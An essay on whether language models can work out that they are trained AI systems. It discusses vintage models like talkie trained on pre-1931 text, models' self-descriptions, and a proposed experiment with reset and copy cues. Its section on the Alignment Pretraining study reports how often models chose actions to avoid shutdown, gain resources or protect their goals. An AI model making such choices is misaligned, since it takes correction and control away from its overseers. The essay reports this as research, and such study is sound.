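Designers now build game-playing agents from language models, so the agents have all this knowledge while they play. In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts at an early Pokémon game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received pictures of the screen, pressed buttons through a software tool and kept notes on its progress. Google DeepMind presented SIMA 2 in November 2025. It uses the company's Gemini model to play a range of 3D games with a virtual keyboard and mouse, and can explain what it is about to do.

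A language model can learn from its training text that its world is bounded and that someone made it, without having to infer this from komi or gravity. The text includes player guides and reviews, and often the names of the game's designers. The model can apply the fifth claim, about machine learning, to itself from the first move.

It is harder for a model to tell whether playing the game is changing its weights. Claude's weights stayed fixed while it played Pokémon. Any improvement it noticed came from its notes and the earlier moves still in its context, like the meta-learning agents' improvement within a block. Claude could reasonably have guessed that it was being trained, since it was improving and is a machine-learning system, but the guess would have been wrong.

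SIMA 2 can be right to believe that its play is being used for training. In one setup, a Gemini model sets tasks and scores the attempts, and DeepMind uses the recorded play to train a later version of the agent. The game looks the same whether or not anyone will train on the recording. To tell the difference, the agent would need a clue from outside the game, such as a line in its prompt, or some knowledge of how DeepMind usually runs it.

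## Language models trained on text from before AI

A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. It falls between the game agent, which has to invent nearly every idea it needs, and the ordinary language model, whose training text explains AI at length. Training text that ends in 1930 includes a great deal about schools, examinations, factories, hypnosis and amnesia, but should contain nothing about modern AI. If such a model could work out from resets and similar cues that somebody had trained it, a system wouldn't need to read about AI to reach that conclusion.

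### Talkie and its relatives

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin", a model with the same architecture, trained with the same amount of computation but on text from today's web. The modern twin does better on standard tests. About half of its lead disappears when questions that would have made no sense in 1930 are left out, and the two models do similarly well on basic language and arithmetic. They suspect that the rest of the gap comes partly from errors in the machine transcription of old print.

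Talkie can make limited use of ideas that are missing from its training text. Given a few example programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, it wrote some correct programs, all either one line long or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that shifts every letter of a message five places along the alphabet, and talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign to write the function that reverses the shift. But adapting an example is much easier than coming up with the idea of a program, and nobody would give talkie examples of an AI discovering that it is an AI.

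Other vintage models are smaller. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, present TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946, and GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters and whose training text ends in 1900. mhla, in *GPT-1905*, describes a related model whose knowledge includes Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. In October 2026, *Wieszcz-XIX* introduced models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* introduced one trained on Classical Chinese.

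Larger models should be possible. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

### What talkie writes about itself

When a user asked talkie to describe itself in human terms, it answered that it was a man, born in Virginia in 1856, who had studied law but never practised. The wording of that request encouraged a human answer. *ArisC's Shortform* reports that talkie also says it is a man, and claims to remember its childhood, when simply asked what it is. When Claude asked whether it was a human or a machine, talkie replied that it was a living being with a body, and that it could love, hate, hope and fear. That question included the correct answer as an option, but this was a single reply in one conversation.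 No published study seems to have put neutral questions to a vintage model many times and counted the answers.

These replies are weak evidence about what talkie believes. Nearly everyone who wrote "I" before 1931 was a person, so a model that predicts such text would probably call itself a man whether or not it had any idea what it was. Someone who replied to ArisC similarly said that nobody knows how much of this is parroting and how much is introspection.

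Modern assistants are not much more reliable on this subject. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that a chat model gave three incompatible accounts of itself, depending on how the request was framed. One request produced an account of a person's day, and another produced an AI's day in about half of the entries and a person's day in the rest. The paper argues that if human diaries in the training text explain the human days, then assistant transcripts explain the phrase "as an AI language model" equally well. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which covers twelve models from six labs, concludes that models' accounts of themselves are generic, and finds no tendency for more capable models to be better at describing how they behave across contexts. A chatbot may arrive at the true answer "I am an AI" in the same way that Talkie arrived at the false answer "I am a man."

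Talkie also seems unable to identify when its training text ends. Landymore, in *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, quotes Duvenaud as saying that the models are "not smart enough yet (as far as we can tell)" to find their cut-off date by introspection. Talkie has no system prompt, the hidden instructions that often include the date for a modern assistant.

Its sense of the present is correspondingly loose. When a user suggested that it was talking to somebody a hundred years in the future, talkie described the railways of 1846 as a current novelty. A person living in 1930 would have known that 1846 was long ago because she remembered the years leading up to 1930 and not the 1840s. Talkie has no such memories, only text from many decades in which writers treat different years as the present. To work out its cut-off date, it would have to notice that it knows very little about anything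 after 1930, and also think of itself as something whose knowledge could stop at a date, which doesn't happen to most people while they can still write.

### Problems with the evidence

Some later text got into talkie's training data. Levine and colleagues found that it had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues measured the leakage by asking models about historical events. Talkie's chat version correctly described and dated 34.5% of 719 events from before its cut-off. It did this for none of 1,025 later events, and for only 0.9% of them, or about nine, when the judge ignored the year. That rate is low, but even a few leaked documents could matter a great deal if they were about computers.

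Leaks are hard to prevent. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a publication that the library had filed under its first year of publication. They also mention a model of nineteenth-century London that sometimes writes "Digitized by Google", which it must have picked up from the scans of its books. A leak would make it easier for a vintage model to guess that it was a machine, so it would cast more doubt on a correct guess than on talkie's claim to be a man.

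Levine and colleagues also used Claude in talkie's later training. They first taught the model to answer questions with material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it toward the ones Claude preferred. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes its behavior less true to the period. After this training, a smaller version wrote in lists, as modern chatbots do. It is unclear how Claude affected talkie's descriptions of itself, since Claude could have favored answers that stayed in period or passed on the habits of an AI assistant.

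Talkie is also small. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 13 times as many. If talkie can't work out what it is, it may have the ideas it needs but reason too poorly to put them together.

It does have many of those ideas, because text from before 1931 is full of artificial people. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot" for factory-made workers who eventually revolt. Psychologists had also studied training. Edward Thorndike's law of effect held that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action that has a satisfying result, which is close to the second of the five claims, that changes follow from one's score. In 1929, Clark Hull and a colleague described a device that imitated a conditioned reflex. A reader who combined these sources could imagine a machine that people had built for a purpose and that changed according to its successes. Such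 a reader would lack the idea that a rule with billions of adjustable numbers could hold a conversation.

A user tried to lead Talkie to that idea, with little success. The user described electrical relays that switch one another on and off, and asked whether an array of them could do fast and accurate calculations. Talkie replied that this was possible in theory, but that the machine would be useless because nobody would be found to operate it.

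An earlier cut-off would remove some of these ideas. The Ranke-4B model with a 1913 cut-off predates Čapek's robots, while the training text of the 1946 model could include early reports of electronic computers. Asking every model in the family the same questions would show whether their answers change as the machines described in their training text become more capable.

### Adding and removing text about AI

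A cut-off date early enough to exclude AI also excludes the internet, most of modern science, and the way people now write. Researchers can instead keep the modern web and remove only the text about AI.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used a list of terms to flag documents that discussed AI or described other intelligent non-human beings negatively. They replaced the flagged documents, about 9% of the text, with repeats of documents from the rest. They trained two other models on all the ordinary text plus artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training data. The AI behaved badly in one model's artificial documents and well in the other's.

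The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. One action was what a developer would want, and the other would help a system gain resources, avoid being shut down or protect its goals. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before they were trained as assistants.

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
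|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Some of the difference remained after all the models had gone through the same training as assistants. With a prompt to behave well, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time in scenarios of the first kind, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

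This experiment measured behavior, not self-knowledge. The prompt told each model that it was an AI assistant, so the model never had to work that out. The results suggest that what a model has read about AI affects how it behaves when told it is an AI assistant, but they don't show whether it would ever reach that conclusion on its own. The filter also left basic facts about AI in the text, so even the model trained on the filtered text probably had the concept of AI. Because of the cost, Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance.

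### An experiment with the twins

Talkie and its modern twin could help answer the question Tice and colleagues left open. In a design original to this discussion, researchers would give both models the same evidence about their situation, without mentioning AI, and compare their conclusions.

The twins first need the same training in answering questions. Only talkie has a chat version; the models' download page, talkie-lm's *talkie-1930-13b*, lists the modern twin only as a base model, which continues text. Luo and colleagues' method would suit both. They took every answer from a source published before 1913 and allowed only words from that source, plus common function words such as "the". However, Claude wrote the first thousand questions, so people would have to check those for modern hints. They would also have to remove any answer in which a speaker says who or what he is. Shared training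 would make the twins write more alike, so people scoring their answers could not easily tell them apart.

The models would then get up to three cues, all of them true:

- **Resets.** The researchers show the model a record of an earlier conversation, including its own replies, and point out that it has no memory of it.
- **Repeated prompts.** They tell it that the same question has arrived 400 times, word for word.
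- **Copies.** They show it ten of its answers next to ten answers from a second running copy, which match to the letter because both copies used the same random choices.

The copies cue has to state outright that the answers match, because the evidence that models recognize their own writing is mixed. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) notes that some models with assistant training have recognized their own writing but base models have not. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found a subtler sign of recognition in models with assistant training. They predict the next word more confidently after their own text than after another model's. Researchers should check whether both twins show this sign after learning to answer questions. If only one does, the copies cue gives that twin extra information.

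After presenting the cues, the researchers would ask for the most likely explanation of the situation. The question would be about "you" in half of the trials and about a stranger in the same situation in the other half, as with Anna and Ben. Three cues make eight combinations, so 500 answers per combination, for each twin and each kind of question, would come to 16,000. People would score each answer on the five claims separately. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has a rule that would be useful for this scoring. It counts a date as evidence that a modern model has taken on a nineteenth-century persona only if the model gives that date as its own present, and it doesn't count a refusal to answer. Likewise, a remark about automata in general should not count as a model's belief about itself.

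Correct answers might be too rare to count, so the researchers should also measure probabilities. Let *M* be the statement "I am a made thing, and others have shaped how I answer", and let *H* be "I am a man who has lost his memory". The effect of the cues is

*K* = [*P*(*M* | cues) / *P*(*H* | cues)] ÷ [*P*(*M* | no cues) / *P*(*H* | no cues)]

Even without cues, Talkie will strongly favor *H* because people wrote its training text. Dividing by the odds without cues removes this initial bias, along with much of the effect of one sentence being longer or more natural than the other. The table gives invented values of *K* for some possible results.

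| Result | *K* for "I" | *K* for a stranger | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern twin fails | 2 | 2 | The test is too hard for models of this size |
| Modern twin succeeds, talkie fails at both | 2 | 2 | Talkie lacks the idea, or can't connect it to the cues |
| Modern twin succeeds, talkie succeeds only for a stranger | 2 | 50 | Talkie has the idea but doesn't apply it to itself |
| Both succeed | 40 | 50 | Older ideas about machines and training are enough |

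The first row gives the modern twin's values, and the other rows give talkie's. A success by talkie would be more informative than one by its twin, because the twin might only be continuing one of the web's many stories about AI systems that lose their memories or meet their copies. If talkie went further and described a network of adjustable numbers, the researchers should check whether modern text had leaked into its training data before concluding that it had reinvented machine learning.

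Strange cues might also make any model write something strange. A further control would use facts that are just as odd but have nothing to do with training, such as that every letter arrives at midnight in green ink. If these raise *K* as much as the real cues do, the models are responding to the strangeness of the prompt.

The twins' weights don't change during the test, so a model that concluded it was currently being trained would be wrong, as Claude would have been while playing Pokémon. To test for that belief, the researchers would have to keep training both twins between questions and give them records of how their answers had changed.

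The twins differ in their knowledge of everything that has changed since 1930, so a gap between them might come from knowing about computers in general rather than about AI. Tice and colleagues' ordinary and filtered models differ much less, and other researchers can use both. If those two were given the same cues, a large gap between them would suggest that text about AI was the cause. If they did equally well while talkie failed, the filtered model might have learned enough from the facts about AI left in its training text, or from what the web says about software, which people also copy, restart and test.
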